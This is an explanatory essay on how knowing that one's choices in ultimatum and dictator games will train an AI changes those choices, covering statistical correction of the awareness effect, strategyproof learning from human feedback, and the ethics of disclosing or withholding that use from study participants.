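| 800, 200 | 700, 450 | 43% | 56% | 0.53 |
| 600, 500 | 560, 540 | 44% | 47% | 0.12 |

The same extra weight raises generosity by 13 points in one round and 3 in the other because the generous option narrows the payoff gap by 350 points in the first and only 80 in the second. A constant shift in log-odds would be wrong for at least one round. The preference model predicts both effects correctly and can also predict rounds that nobody has played, if the extra weight stays the same.

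Besides any motive to teach the AI, λ includes any wish to look good or please the researcher. It may also have the wrong form, since modeling someone who wants the AI to split everything equally requires a term for inequality, not a larger weight on the partner's payoff. And if awareness makes people take more care, σ will be larger for the informed group. Using one σ for everyone could make this extra consistency look like a change in preferences, so it is safer to estimate σ separately for each group.

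### Why a correct average is not enough

Applying the same correction to everyone can produce the right average even if the result is wrong for every individual. For the four invented participants from earlier, the smallest acceptable offer rises by 75 cents on average when they know about the training. Subtracting 75 cents from each participant's figure would correct the average, but it would give the wrong result for anyone whose figure had changed by a different amount.

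| Participant | Aware | Corrected by 75 cents | Actually unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | $2.25 | $1 |
| B | $2 | $1.25 | $2 |
| C | $4 | $3.25 | $3 |
| D | $4 | $3.25 | $4 |
| Average | $3.25 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

If an AI offered each person their corrected minimum, B and D would refuse. An AI that offered everyone $2 would also predict the result badly, because the corrected data suggest that only B would accept, when both A and B would. These errors matter most for an AI like the one in Frankfurt, which learned from one person's choices in order to decide for that person.

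Mixing people who read the notice with people who skipped it causes a similar error. Suppose again that 30% read it, and that acceptance falls from 50% to 35% among readers but stays at 50% among non-readers. Adding the assignment effect of 4.5 points to everyone gives the correct overall rate of 50%, but puts readers at 39.5% and non-readers at 54.5%. The AI would learn that the two groups have different preferences, although they would have accepted at the same rate without the notice. Adding the reader effect of 15 points to everyone is worse because it raises the overall rate to 60.5%.

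If researchers know who read the notice, they could add 15 points for those people only. If they don't, they at least need the share of people who read the notice to be the same in the experiment as in the data they are correcting. If only 10% of a company's customers read the notice, the assignment effect among all its customers is 1.5 points, and a correction of 4.5 points would be three times the right size.

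The correction also has chance error, which affects everything the AI learns. With 167 people in each group, a shift of 0.62 in log-odds has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.18 to 1.06. An aware acceptance rate of 35% could therefore be corrected to anything from 39% to 61%. More data from aware people would not narrow this range, because every choice gets the same uncertain correction. A sensible check would be to train several versions of the AI, each with a different shift from the interval, and see whether their decisions differ.

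The effect may also change with the setting. The Frankfurt data allow a rough check, using two groups of dictators who might have to swap payoffs with their partners. One of these groups was also training the algorithm for a future pair. In rounds where the selfish option lowered the pair's total earnings, this group chose it 26.9% of the time and the other group 38.3%, a difference of about 0.53 in log-odds.

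If the same shift had applied to rounds where the selfish option raised total earnings, selfish choices there would have fallen from 92.5% to about 88%. They rose to 95.7%, though this increase could be due to chance. The comparison concerns the effect of a future pair, not of awareness, but it is still a reason not to assume that a shift measured in one kind of round will hold in another.

A change in the AI can also make a correction outdated. Cen and colleagues point out that behavior recorded under one recommendation algorithm may not represent how people would behave under another. A company that measures the awareness effect and then changes how its algorithm learns may have to measure the effect again.

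### What did correction achieve in surveys?

Kolenikov and Kennedy tested their methods on a survey of American life that randomly assigned 13% of its sample to telephone interviews. Most of the rest answered online. Answers to 19 of the 297 questions differed significantly between telephone and web, and only four of these differences remained clear after they accounted for demographics and the number of tests.

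One of the four questions asked whether people had given time to help close family in the past year. About 93% said yes by telephone and 76% online. Kolenikov and Kennedy assumed that people exaggerate their good deeds to an interviewer, so they adjusted the telephone answers to match the web answers. Their simulation method lowered the telephone figure to 73%, but the standard error of that figure rose from 2.7 to 9.1 points, partly because only 93 people were in the telephone group. The estimate for the whole survey moved much less, from 77.1% to 74.4%, because most answers came from the web.

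The correction had a larger effect on people whom interviewers telephoned because they had not responded online, lowering their figure from 75% to 60%. Perhaps people who ignore survey invitations are also less likely to help their families, or perhaps the telephone affected their answers less than it affected those of people assigned to it at random, and the correction went too far. The survey could not show which explanation was right because nobody knew how much these people had really helped. Kolenikov and Kennedy found only one other academic or federal survey in the United States that had built such a correction into its official estimates. They think such corrections are rare partly because there is no reliable standard for comparison.

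Jans, ZuWallack and colleagues applied three such methods to three health questions in New York City (*How Hard Is it to Remove Mode Effects in Multimode Surveys?*). They had 1,433 telephone interviews and 902 answers by mail or web, and treated the telephone as the standard. Ordinary weighting by age, education and other characteristics had already removed most of the difference for two of the questions. The more elaborate methods moved the estimates by less than 1.5 points, and all of them had similar overall error.

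This was also a fairly easy test, because Jans and colleagues judged the corrected estimates by how close they came to the telephone estimate, and both used data from the telephone interviews.

Without random assignment, even the direction of the effect can depend on the method. *Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Survey Data Using Covariate Adjustment Models* (Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs, 2014) analyzed a Belgian survey about people's opinions of surveys. Interviewers visited people who did not return a paper questionnaire, so the two groups probably differed from the start.

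The researchers tried two models. One used characteristics such as age and education to account for who answered on paper and who answered face to face, and it implied that people gave more positive opinions of surveys on paper. The other used how pleasant people found the questionnaire to account for why an interviewer would change their answers, and it implied that they were more positive face to face. The second result is easier to believe, because people tend to be polite to interviewers. But each model relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

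Random assignment to different disclosures avoids this problem. It returns if researchers compare people who agreed to AI training with people who refused, even if the model includes a variable for agreement. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025) explain in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?* that when people's characteristics affect which survey mode they use, adjusting for mode can create false relationships between those characteristics.

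They recommend considering estimates from outside the survey, ideally from people who answered the same questions in both ways. This is harder with awareness because people cannot unlearn what they know. The next best source is a randomized experiment whose result applies to the people in the survey.

Wright, Tomova and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement*, corrected data from two large British studies in this way. They first assigned 1,692 people to answer online, by video or in person. People reported life satisfaction 0.27 standard deviations lower online than in person, one of the largest differences. The researchers then removed the effects of being interviewed in person from the in-person answers in the two studies. This changed the relationships between answers by only 0.004 standard deviations on average.

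This is reassuring for those studies, but less so for AI training. Only about 10% to 20% of their participants had answered in person, whereas all the choices that train an AI may come from people who know about that use. Subtracting the same amount from every choice also leaves the relationships in the data unchanged. The AI would predict lower minimum offers for everyone, but it would learn the same things about who wants more than whom, and why, as it would from the uncorrected choices.

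Survey researchers can also look up effects that others have measured. Tomova, Silverwood and Wright's *mode effects database* collects estimates from experiments up to March 2025 and can be searched by question and population. Research on AI training is far from having such a database.

### Testing a correction on unaware choices

Randomized disclosure gives researchers an uninformed group, whose choices are the ones they are trying to reproduce. Many surveys lack such a group. Before estimating anything, researchers can set aside a random part of it, perhaps a third. They then use the rest to estimate the awareness effect, correct the informed group's choices, train the AI, and test how well it predicts the choices they set aside. They should set aside all of each selected person's answers, because the person's other answers would make the held-out ones too easy to predict.

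The correction is worth the added work only if the corrected AI does better than an AI trained on uncorrected aware choices. If the researchers may train on unaware choices, the corrected AI should also do better than an AI trained only on those.

The share of choices the AI predicts correctly is a poor measure of success. Suppose unaware people accept an offer half the time. An uncorrected AI that estimates the chance at 35% will predict a refusal every time and be right half the time. A perfectly corrected AI cannot do better than half either. Comparing predicted and actual acceptance rates for each kind of offer is more informative. Measuring an actual rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 384 answers from different people, so testing six kinds of offer could take about 2,300.

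If the AI will face new situations, researchers should test the correction on situations they didn't use to estimate the effect. They could estimate the effect on offers of $1 and $3 and test the correction on offers of $2, or estimate it in the ultimatum game and test it in the dictator game. A correction that works only for the offers used to estimate it has little advantage over using the choices of unaware participants.

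Researchers can use held-out groups to check whether a correction is right on average, but not whether it is right for each person. A correction would pass whether awareness changed everyone's choices a little or a few people's choices a lot, as long as the acceptance rates were the same. To distinguish these cases, researchers can disclose the training between two blocks of choices. They can then correct each person's choices from the second block and compare them with that person's choices from the first, allowing for any change in the group that was never told.

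Withdrawals from the uninformed group can bias this test too. To keep the test fair, researchers should settle on a correction method before looking at the held-out choices. If they try ten corrections on those choices and keep the best, they need new choices to measure how well it works.

### Learning from people who try to influence the AI

Researchers increasingly try to prevent people from distorting the data in the first place. Much of this work concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare an AI's possible responses and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that this feedback depends on how developers choose and pay the people who give it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that people who understand how the AI combines their answers may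 have reason to misreport their preferences.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each person has fixed true preferences about what the AI does but may report different ones. A training method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get an AI they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic person can make the AI almost arbitrarily bad.

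They also find that with k people, a fully strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or a tenth with ten people. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

Their own method provides only approximate protection and needs further assumptions about the situations and behaviors available to the AI. It estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median instead of the mean, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. For example, suppose five people want an AI to put weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on other people's payoffs. Both the mean and the median are 0.4. If the last person exaggerates and reports 1.0, the mean rises to 0.48 but the median stays at 0.4.

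Taking the median doesn't help if awareness changes everyone's weights. If the same five people would each have shown a weight 0.15 lower when unaware, their median would have been 0.25. They may have honestly reported that they want the AI to be more generous than they are. A strategyproof method is meant to recover that wish, so it won't necessarily recover how they would have divided the money in private.

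Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that people care only about how the AI behaves in the end. In the ultimatum game, the cost of refusing offers limits how far people will go to influence the AI. Raising the payoffs might therefore reduce strategic choices. Someone willing to give up 50 points to teach the AI will make a generous choice that costs 34 points, but not if the researchers triple the payoffs and it costs 102. But higher stakes may also change the choices people make when they don't know they are training an AI.

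Other models make different assumptions about why people distort their answers:

- *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyzes two parties whose reported preferences shape an AI over many rounds, and proves that neither can gain by misreporting. In that model there is nothing to correct.
- *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) comes closer to the teaching motive. Its users deliberately distort their ratings to improve other people's recommendations, and under the model's assumptions nobody ends up worse off.
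- *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work usually assumes professional annotators under contract. For ordinary users, it proposes showing responses from a stronger and a weaker AI, and giving more weight to users whose preferences reflect the known difference in quality.

The check in *Users as Annotators* could catch people who click at random, but probably not people who are trying to teach the AI, since they have good reason to pay attention. It would also be hard to use on choices about dividing money, because there is no agreed better answer to compare them with.

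None of these methods estimates what people would have chosen without knowing about the training. They could be combined with randomized disclosure, for instance by taking the median after correcting each informed person's estimated weight. But the correction would still have to come from an uninformed group, and taking the median would not make the correction more accurate.

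## Should an AI learn from aware or from unaware choices?

Correcting aware choices makes sense only if the AI should learn from unaware ones. Learning from unaware choices is reasonable for an AI that has to predict people who don't know it is learning from them. It is much less reasonable for an AI that will divide things between people, because someone who pays to reject an unfair offer, knowing the AI will learn from that choice, may be telling the developers how the AI should behave.

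### The case for unaware choices

People who don't know about the training respond only to the immediate stakes. Someone who accepts $2 out of $10 shows that they would rather have the $2 than stop the proposer from keeping $8. An AI trained on many such choices learns how people trade money against fairness when nothing else depends on their choice.

People who don't know about the AI also can't try to steer it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show the danger with an example in which one person strongly disagrees with everyone else. This person can change the AI's behavior on things others care about by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

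Even well-meaning teachers may teach different things. Treiman and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether a fair system for allocating kidneys should favor patients who have waited longest, are a certain age or have the most urgent need. They also worry that people will train an AI to agree with them. A doctor who taught an AI to confirm their diagnoses, for example, might become less open to evidence against them. If the doctor didn't know their choices were training the AI, those choices would still reflect the same biases, but the doctor wouldn't be making an extra effort to pass them on.

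People who do not know that their choices will train an AI can also use those choices to send a message. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* describes a variant in which rejecting an offer does not change what the proposer gets. People still reject unfair offers, apparently to show that they want no part in an unfair deal. Subtracting the awareness effect would remove only the messages to the AI and leave those to the proposer in the data.

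Unaware choices are not a fixed baseline either. In the 2024 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people kept rejecting unfair offers after the training had ended, so someone who has trained an AI before may choose differently in a later study even if they don't know its purpose.

### The case for aware choices

A participant who rejects $2 in the ultimatum experiments gives up as much as ten cents. If they do this because they think an AI should treat people fairly, they are instructing the AI, and the lost money is some evidence that they mean it. Subtracting the awareness effect discards that instruction, so the AI learns from their choice that $2 is acceptable, which is the opposite of what they meant to teach it.

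Elections also depend on people knowing that their choices count. This knowledge may lead them to vote differently from how they would answer an idle question about the candidates, but nobody would adjust the ballots to remove that effect.

The economics paper *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes *revealed preferences*, which account for what people do, from *normative preferences*, which represent their actual interests. It recommends giving more weight to the choices of people who know what they are doing, and some weight to what people say they want. Both recommendations seem to favor aware choices.

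But Beshears and colleagues also warn that a little education often changes nothing. In one case, a two-page survey explained to workers how to benefit from their employer's contributions to a savings plan, but those who weren't in the plan still didn't join. One sentence about AI training is even less education than that. Participants in the ultimatum game didn't know how the AI would learn from them, so they couldn't be sure what a rejection would teach it.

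Developers who cannot tell whether people are teaching have to decide which mistake is safer. Milli and Dragan compared a robot that takes people's actions at face value with a robot that assumes people are teaching and adjusts for this. If U(person, robot) is how well the two do together, then

U(teacher, face-value robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, face-value robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, adjusting robot).

The first inequality holds because teaching helps even a robot that assumes the person isn't teaching. The second holds because that assumption is the best one for learning from someone who really isn't teaching. Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is therefore riskier than failing to notice that they are.

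Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on data from 60 people who had to cross a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Even when people were trying to teach, the adjusting robot did slightly worse, though this could have been chance. A likely reason is that people vary in how much they teach. Estimating how much each person was teaching did not help.

This is a reason to be careful about adjusting aware choices, but it does not settle what the AI should learn, because the proof assumes that the person and the robot share one goal. Someone who teaches an AI a rule they don't follow themselves has two goals, and the developers have to choose which one the AI should learn.

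### Which choice would people stand by?

Perhaps the AI should learn from whichever choice a person would endorse after thinking about it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping the host will move the bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having an impulsive self, who takes the next chip, and a thoughtful self, who looks ahead, and they treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual ones.

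In their model, behavior can mislead even a company that wants to make people happy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone wants to watch five videos on average. Each of those is worth 2 to them, further videos are worth nothing, and every video takes time worth 1. If each video has a 50% chance of drawing them straight into the next, they watch one too many on average and gain 10 − 6 = 4. If the chance rises to 75%, they watch three too many and gain only 10 − 8 = 2, but the company sees them watching more and concludes that they are happier. At 90%, the visit would be worth 10 − 14 = −4, so someone who foresaw this would stay away.

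An unaware person who accepts $2 may be like the guest with the chips, taking the money because it is there, without wanting an AI that offers people $2. On this view, a message about training gives people a chance to choose more thoughtfully.

However, rejecting an unfair offer may be the impulsive choice. In *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, 306 people responded to 20 offers, and those who scored higher on a measure of reflective thinking accepted more of them. This fits Treiman and colleagues' 2025 conclusion that people rely on intuition when they train an AI. Telling people that their choices train an AI may therefore strengthen an impulse instead of making them reflect.

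Accepting isn't necessarily wiser, though. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* contrasts two explanations of why people reject money. Anger may override their interests, or they may prefer to punish bad behavior or avoid an unequal outcome. As its title suggests, the paper favors the second explanation, which would mean that a person who rejects $2 gets what they want.

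Aware people may even teach the AI less than they would like to. Teaching costs money now for a benefit that comes later, and Beshears and colleagues show how people can reverse such decisions. Suppose that teaching costs 4 and its later benefit is 6, and that a person counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value. A week beforehand, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so teaching is worth

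½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1.

When the moment comes, the cost counts in full and teaching is worth

½ × 6 − 4 = −1.

The person plans to teach the AI but takes the money instead. Their choice when aware is more selfish than the one they wanted to make, and subtracting an awareness effect would move it even further from their plan.

### Predicting people and acting for them

Whether an AI should learn from aware or unaware choices depends on what the AI will do. Neither kind of choice is always the better guide to what a person wants.

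| The AI's task | What it should learn from |
|---|---|
| Predict people who don't know that it learns from them | Unaware choices, or corrected ones |
| Predict people who do know | Aware choices |
| Decide on behalf of one person | The choices that this person wants it to follow |
| Divide things between other people | Explicit instructions and rules, with aware choices as further evidence |

Even an AI that only makes predictions doesn't always need unaware choices. In the earlier example, people accepted 50% of unfair offers when unaware and 35% after reading a notice. If 30% of the customers an AI will meet have read the notice, it needs to predict an acceptance rate of 45.5%. Correcting the data to the unaware rate of 50% would make its predictions worse.

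In a dictator game, people weigh their own payoff against someone else's, but an AI that allocates places in a homeless shelter to strangers has no stake in the outcome. Even if it trained on a perfect record of unaware choices, it would learn a selfishness that has no role in its task. Klockmann and colleagues note that the people who supply training data are not impartial spectators. They recommend that developers give such systems explicit moral rules instead of only having them imitate people, but leave open which rules.

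### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Hiding which share someone will get is one way to make their choice impartial. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi argued that a moral judgment is the choice a person would make if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Rawls rejected using probabilities behind the veil of ignorance and thought people would protect whoever ends up worst off.

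Harsanyi's chooser and Rawls's chooser can disagree. Suppose one division gives two people 900 and 300 points, and another gives them 550 and 450. If a point is worth the same to everyone, Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first division because the average is 600 instead of 500. Rawls's chooser prefers the second because the worse-off person gets 450 instead of 300.

The Frankfurt dictators all knew about the AI training, but they were much less selfish when they might have to swap places with their partner. So there is no single set of aware preferences that could replace the unaware ones, because what people teach an AI depends partly on which role they expect to have when it makes its decisions.

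It is harder to say whether the uncertainty revealed what these dictators thought was fair. In the group with linked earnings and a possible swap, someone who cared only about expected earnings would have taken the selfish option in 80% of rounds. The actual dictators took it in 59%. Klockmann and colleagues think this had less to do with fear of losing out than with a broader perspective, because the dictator was not always the better-off player and a swap would not always have left the dictator worse off.

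Even if the dictators were partly protecting themselves, their choices would have been impartial in Harsanyi's sense had they been equally likely to receive either share. Because most of what they stood to earn still came from their own share, their choices were less selfish than usual but not impartial. An AI that will divide things between strangers could learn more from a game in which every participant is equally likely to receive each share.

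The same dictators nearly always took the selfish option when it raised the pair's total earnings. This fits Harsanyi's rule better than Rawls's, but the evidence is weak because in some of those rounds the selfish option also paid the partner more.

### When is it ethical to correct people's choices?

Someone who agrees to let their choices train an AI hasn't necessarily agreed to let researchers adjust those choices first. Researchers could ask for that permission separately, with a sentence such as "We may adjust your answers to estimate what you would have chosen without knowing about the AI."

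This permission matters most if the correction reverses something a person did on purpose. In the earlier example, the simulation method turned 15 of every 65 refusals into acceptances. A participant who gave up ten cents to teach the AI to be fair could end up in the training data as someone who accepted the offer.

Removing the influence of a webcam picture or a wish to please the researcher is easier to defend, because few participants would want the AI to learn from either. But subtracting the whole awareness effect also removes any instruction that participants meant to give the AI.

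The choice between aware and unaware data should also depend on who gains from the correction. Suppose a company uses an AI to bargain with customers, and the AI offers the average minimum that participants said they would accept. Aware participants wanted at least $3.25 on average, and the correction lowers this to $2.50. The company then saves 75 cents on every offer that a customer accepts. Customers get lower offers, even though participants may have given up money to secure better ones for them. The same correction would be much less troubling in a study meant only to predict how often people accept low offers.

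The people an AI will affect may not be among those whose choices it learns from. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the people who supply the data represent the population whose preferences matter. That would be a poor assumption for an AI that assigns shelter places after learning from students or from workers on a research website. People who need shelter would have no say, whether the AI learned from aware or unaware choices. Developers could show them what the AI would decide after training on corrected and uncorrected data, and ask which decisions they find more acceptable. Their answers would reflect their own interests, but the same is true of the choices people make as the dictator in a dictator game.

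### What happens if people know about the correction?

People who know that researchers will subtract the effect of their teaching may exaggerate the teaching to compensate, or decide that it isn't worth paying for. The table shows what happens if unaware people want at least $2.50, aware people want at least $3.25, and researchers still subtract 75 cents.

| Response to the correction | Minimum that people demand | Minimum that the AI learns |
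|---|---|---|
| No change | $3.25 | $2.50 |
| They exaggerate to cancel the correction | $4.00 | $3.25 |
| They stop teaching | $2.50 | $1.75 |

If people stop teaching, the AI learns a figure lower than even the unaware one. If half exaggerate and half stop teaching, the average demand is still $3.25, so the correction seems to work even though it is wrong for everyone.

Researchers could measure the awareness effect again after announcing the correction, but this might lead to further exaggeration. Let m be the minimum a person would demand if unaware, g the minimum they want the AI to learn, and c the correction they expect. Suppose they choose their actual demand x to make

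k(x − m)² + (x − c − g)²

as small as possible, where k reflects how much they mind giving up money. The best choice raises their demand by

x − m = (g − m + c) / (1 + k).

With m = $2.50, g = $4.00 and k = 1, people add 75 cents when they expect no correction. If they expect researchers to subtract 75 cents, they add about $1.13. If researchers then subtract $1.13, they add about $1.31. The added amount settles at $1.50, so people demand $4.00. The correction is then accurate again and the AI learns $2.50, but people exaggerate twice as much as they did at the start.

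No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to a correction they know about. The closest evidence is the music experiment and survey by Cen and colleagues, in which participants adapted to what they thought the algorithm tracked. Some also described using private browsing or keeping separate accounts for different moods, while many said they did not want to manipulate an algorithm. But in the ultimatum game, people behaved much the same regardless of whom the AI would affect, so they might also ignore a correction.

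An experiment could randomly tell half of the informed participants about the correction. If their choices stayed the same, they were probably not trying to steer the AI, and subtracting the awareness effect would discard little that they meant to teach it. If their choices changed, the correction would be harder to justify and less accurate. The test is imperfect because some people might miss the announcement, and others might reject unfair offers on principle, whatever the AI learned.

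Keeping the correction secret would prevent these reactions, but then participants could not agree to it.

### Asking people what they want the AI to learn

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by asking participants which of their choices the AI should learn from. This is easiest when a study discloses the training after the first of two blocks, because informed participants will have made both unaware and aware choices. At the end, they could see the two sets side by side and pick one.

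The form should not have a preselected answer. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies where 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the savings plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically. Another company required employees to make an explicit decision, and about 95% did.

Asking people only whether the AI has understood them may reveal little. On average, the Frankfurt dictators gave the algorithm's decision 4.3 out of 5 for how well it matched their true preferences. The ratings didn't differ significantly between groups, even though some groups had been much more selfish than others.

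People who pick which set of choices the AI should learn from know about the training, so their answer is also an aware choice. This is appropriate for finding out what they want the AI to do, but it would be a problem for predicting how they behave when unaware.

Researchers could also collect instructions separately, with a question such as "How should an AI divide $10 between two strangers?" Participants would then have less need to send a message by rejecting money. *Heartbeat and Economic Decisions* reports that Xiao and Houser found fewer rejections of unfair offers when responders could write to the proposer. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports a similar result in a different game, but only when the emotions were communicated to someone else. A comment box is therefore more likely to change behavior if participants believe that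 someone will read it.

Researchers would need to mention the question before the game. They could test its effect by mentioning it to only a random half of the informed group. If rejections in that half fell toward the unaware group's rate, informed participants had probably been using rejections partly to send a message.

People can exaggerate more easily when giving instructions, which is free, than when making choices that cost them money. The median method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose would help, but it works best when each person's answers cover the full range of things the AI might do. A single question would therefore not be enough.

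Researchers can also publish both corrected and uncorrected data and explain what each is suitable for. A bargaining company might choose the version that saves it money, so participants should be able to allow one use and refuse the other.

Comparing the versions would also show where the choice of target matters. In the bargaining example, $1 is below the average minimum in both versions and $5 is above it in both, but $3 is above it in only one. Beshears and colleagues suggest that governments should advise people only when different measures of their interests support the same advice. By the same rule, the AI could handle offers of $1 and $5 itself and leave offers of $3 to a person.

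## Is it honest to tell some participants less, or to tell them later?

Telling participants later can be honest if they agreed that researchers would withhold some information, and if they can keep their choices out of the AI's training data once they learn about the training. Telling them less and never explaining the rest is much harder to defend, even if everything they read is true.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

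The economist Uri Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, distinguishes lying from deceiving. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deceiving means leading someone to believe something that the speaker thinks is untrue, which is possible without lying. For example, a 58-year-old man who says that his age is closer to 50 than to 40 is telling the truth, but a stranger may conclude that he is in his late forties.

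Researchers can also leave a topic unmentioned. They always leave something out, such as their hypothesis or the results of earlier studies, and most participants don't mind. Withholding becomes a problem when participants would want to know the missing fact, perhaps because they would have refused to take part or chosen differently if they had known it. In *authorized concealment*, participants agree beforehand that researchers will withhold a specified kind of information.

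| | Example from a study whose data will train an AI |
|---|---|
| Lying | "No AI will learn from your answers." |
| Misleading with a true statement | "A researcher will read your answers," when their main use is to train an AI |
| Withholding | A consent form that describes the game and the payments but does not mention AI |
| Authorized concealment | "We will explain one use of your answers after the game. You can then refuse it." |

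The awareness effect is some evidence of whether people would want to know. If informed people reject more unfair offers, the others might have used the same information if they had been told. So a large effect gives researchers a reason to worry about what they withheld. However, a message about AI might change the choices of people who don't care what the AI learns, and someone who objects strongly to the training might choose the same way regardless. Researchers can find out more directly by asking people afterward whether they would have wanted to know before they chose.

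### How honest are the three disclosures?

Telling participants about the AI training can also be dishonest. "Your choices will train an AI system called Divider" is a lie if the researchers have no plans to build Divider. It is misleading if they intend to correct the choices before training, because the AI will then learn something different from what the participants chose.

The sample wording for general disclosure was "We may use your answers in research and in the development of technology." If the researchers have already decided to train an AI, "may" wrongly suggests that they are still deciding. Changing it to "will" fixes that, but some readers will imagine a better website, not an AI that divides money between strangers. USC Schaeffer's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* raises the similar question of whether it is deceptive to call an outcome "random" if its probability is 25% or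 75%. The word is accurate, but many people will assume that the odds are even.

If participants never learn more, general disclosure withholds a fact that matters to at least some of them. If the researchers explain everything afterward and ask for permission, it becomes a form of delayed disclosure that starts with a vague hint.

The main risk with delayed disclosure is that other parts of the study will mislead participants. An advertisement for "a study of decisions about money" is true but incomplete, whereas a promise on a form to use the answers "only for research" may be false. A neutral message about how long the rounds take is harmless because it implies nothing about the data. If a participant asks during the game what the answers are for, the researchers can honestly reply that they will explain at the end and that the participant may stop now, but they shouldn't invent a less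 interesting purpose.

### What do economists and psychologists allow?

Experimental economists ban deception, which is a stricter rule than psychologists follow. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, list this ban among four practices that distinguish economic experiments from psychological research on decision making. The other three are giving participants a precise script, repeating the task and paying people according to their performance.

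Vernon Smith, one of the economists who established the ban, later wrote that his real reason was that deception is immoral. Gneezy also describes practical reasons. Someone who doubts that the other player in a dictator game exists has no reason to share money with them, and deception in one study can make people distrust the next. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants and told them afterward. Fewer of these participants returned for a later study, and many who did behaved differently.

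Economists agree much more about false statements than about omissions. John Hey wrote in 1998 that not telling people something is very different from telling them something wrong, and that only the latter is deception. Hertwig and Ortmann later described a consensus that researchers may withhold their hypotheses and the range of experimental conditions. Under that consensus, researchers could omit that other participants are reading a different message. It is less clear that they could omit what they will do with a participant's own answers.

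Gary Charness, Anya Samek and Jeroen van de Ven surveyed 788 experimental economists about such gray areas. According to USC Schaeffer, the economists considered the strategic omission of relevant information one of the most deceptive practices in the survey, along with using bots or actors posing as participants. Opinions varied widely, and many economists were more tolerant when the topic was important and there was no other way to study it. The former student participants in the survey seemed less worried about the consequences. About three quarters said they would take part in experiments at least as often after learning that one had deceived them. But most of them hadn't known that their university's economics laboratory banned deception, so the ban did little to earn their trust.

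Whether a study meets the condition that there is no other way depends on its goal. Researchers who only want to measure the awareness effect have another way, which is to randomize the training use and not train the AI on the uninformed group's choices. Researchers who want to train an AI on unaware choices have no real alternative to telling people afterward, since asking permission first would make them aware, but these participants also have the most reason to object to the delay.

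Psychologists have long used deception. Gneezy notes that their ethical guidelines are meant to limit it to important studies that can't be done without it. The American Psychological Association's code also requires researchers to explain any deception as early as is feasible, which is called *debriefing*, and to let participants withdraw their data. In most psychology experiments, debriefing corrects a false belief about something already over. In a study of AI training use, the training is still to come, so researchers also have to ask participants whether they will allow it.

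Even honest debriefing can make later studies harder. If a research website has 10,000 regular participants and each study debriefs 300 of them, chosen at random, then after ten studies about 26% will have learned that their answers were meant to train an AI. If they then assume that every study trains an AI and choose accordingly, an awareness effect of 75 cents will look like one of about 55 cents. Each debriefing can therefore leave fewer unaware participants for all researchers who recruit from the same website.

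### Does disclosure improve or spoil the data?

People who collect data for AI disagree about whether disclosure helps them. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design online tasks such as labeling hate speech. The interviews were about warning workers that a task might distress them, not about telling them that their answers would train an AI, but the designers faced a similar conflict between informing people and getting the answers they wanted.

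Some thought warnings improved the data. One designer had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers adequately. Others believed openness gave them a good reputation, which attracted careful workers.

Others worried about influencing the answers. A designer of a task on labeling bias in job advertisements recommended describing the subject in general terms and leaving out details that might affect what workers wrote. Another described telling people that the task was about their opinions of a computer system. Some also feared that extensive warnings or screening would leave them with too few workers.

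These are the designers' impressions, and Qian and colleagues did not measure whether warnings changed the quality of the answers. Both groups could be right, because people may write more carefully after a warning and also write something different. The interviews show why a researcher shouldn't be the only judge of whether a fact is important enough to disclose. A researcher who expects disclosure to spoil the data has a reason to decide that participants don't need to know.

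### Can people consent without knowing about the AI?

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes participation in AI as a ladder. People must be informed before they can consent, and they must consent before they can have real influence over what happens. On this view, consent without the necessary information is not true consent, so someone who agreed to "a study of decisions about money" has not agreed to train an AI.

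This is a good objection to general disclosure without a later explanation, but it is weaker against delayed disclosure. In that design, participants agree to play a game before they know about the AI, then decide whether it may learn from their choices once they know everything. The second decision can be fully informed even though the first was not.

Participants have still lost the chance to decide how to play with the AI in mind, and some might not have wanted to take part at all. If the game took six minutes and they keep their pay, this is a small loss, but the researchers can't give the time back. They can partly make up for it by offering another round of choices, with full information, to anyone who wants to teach the AI something different.

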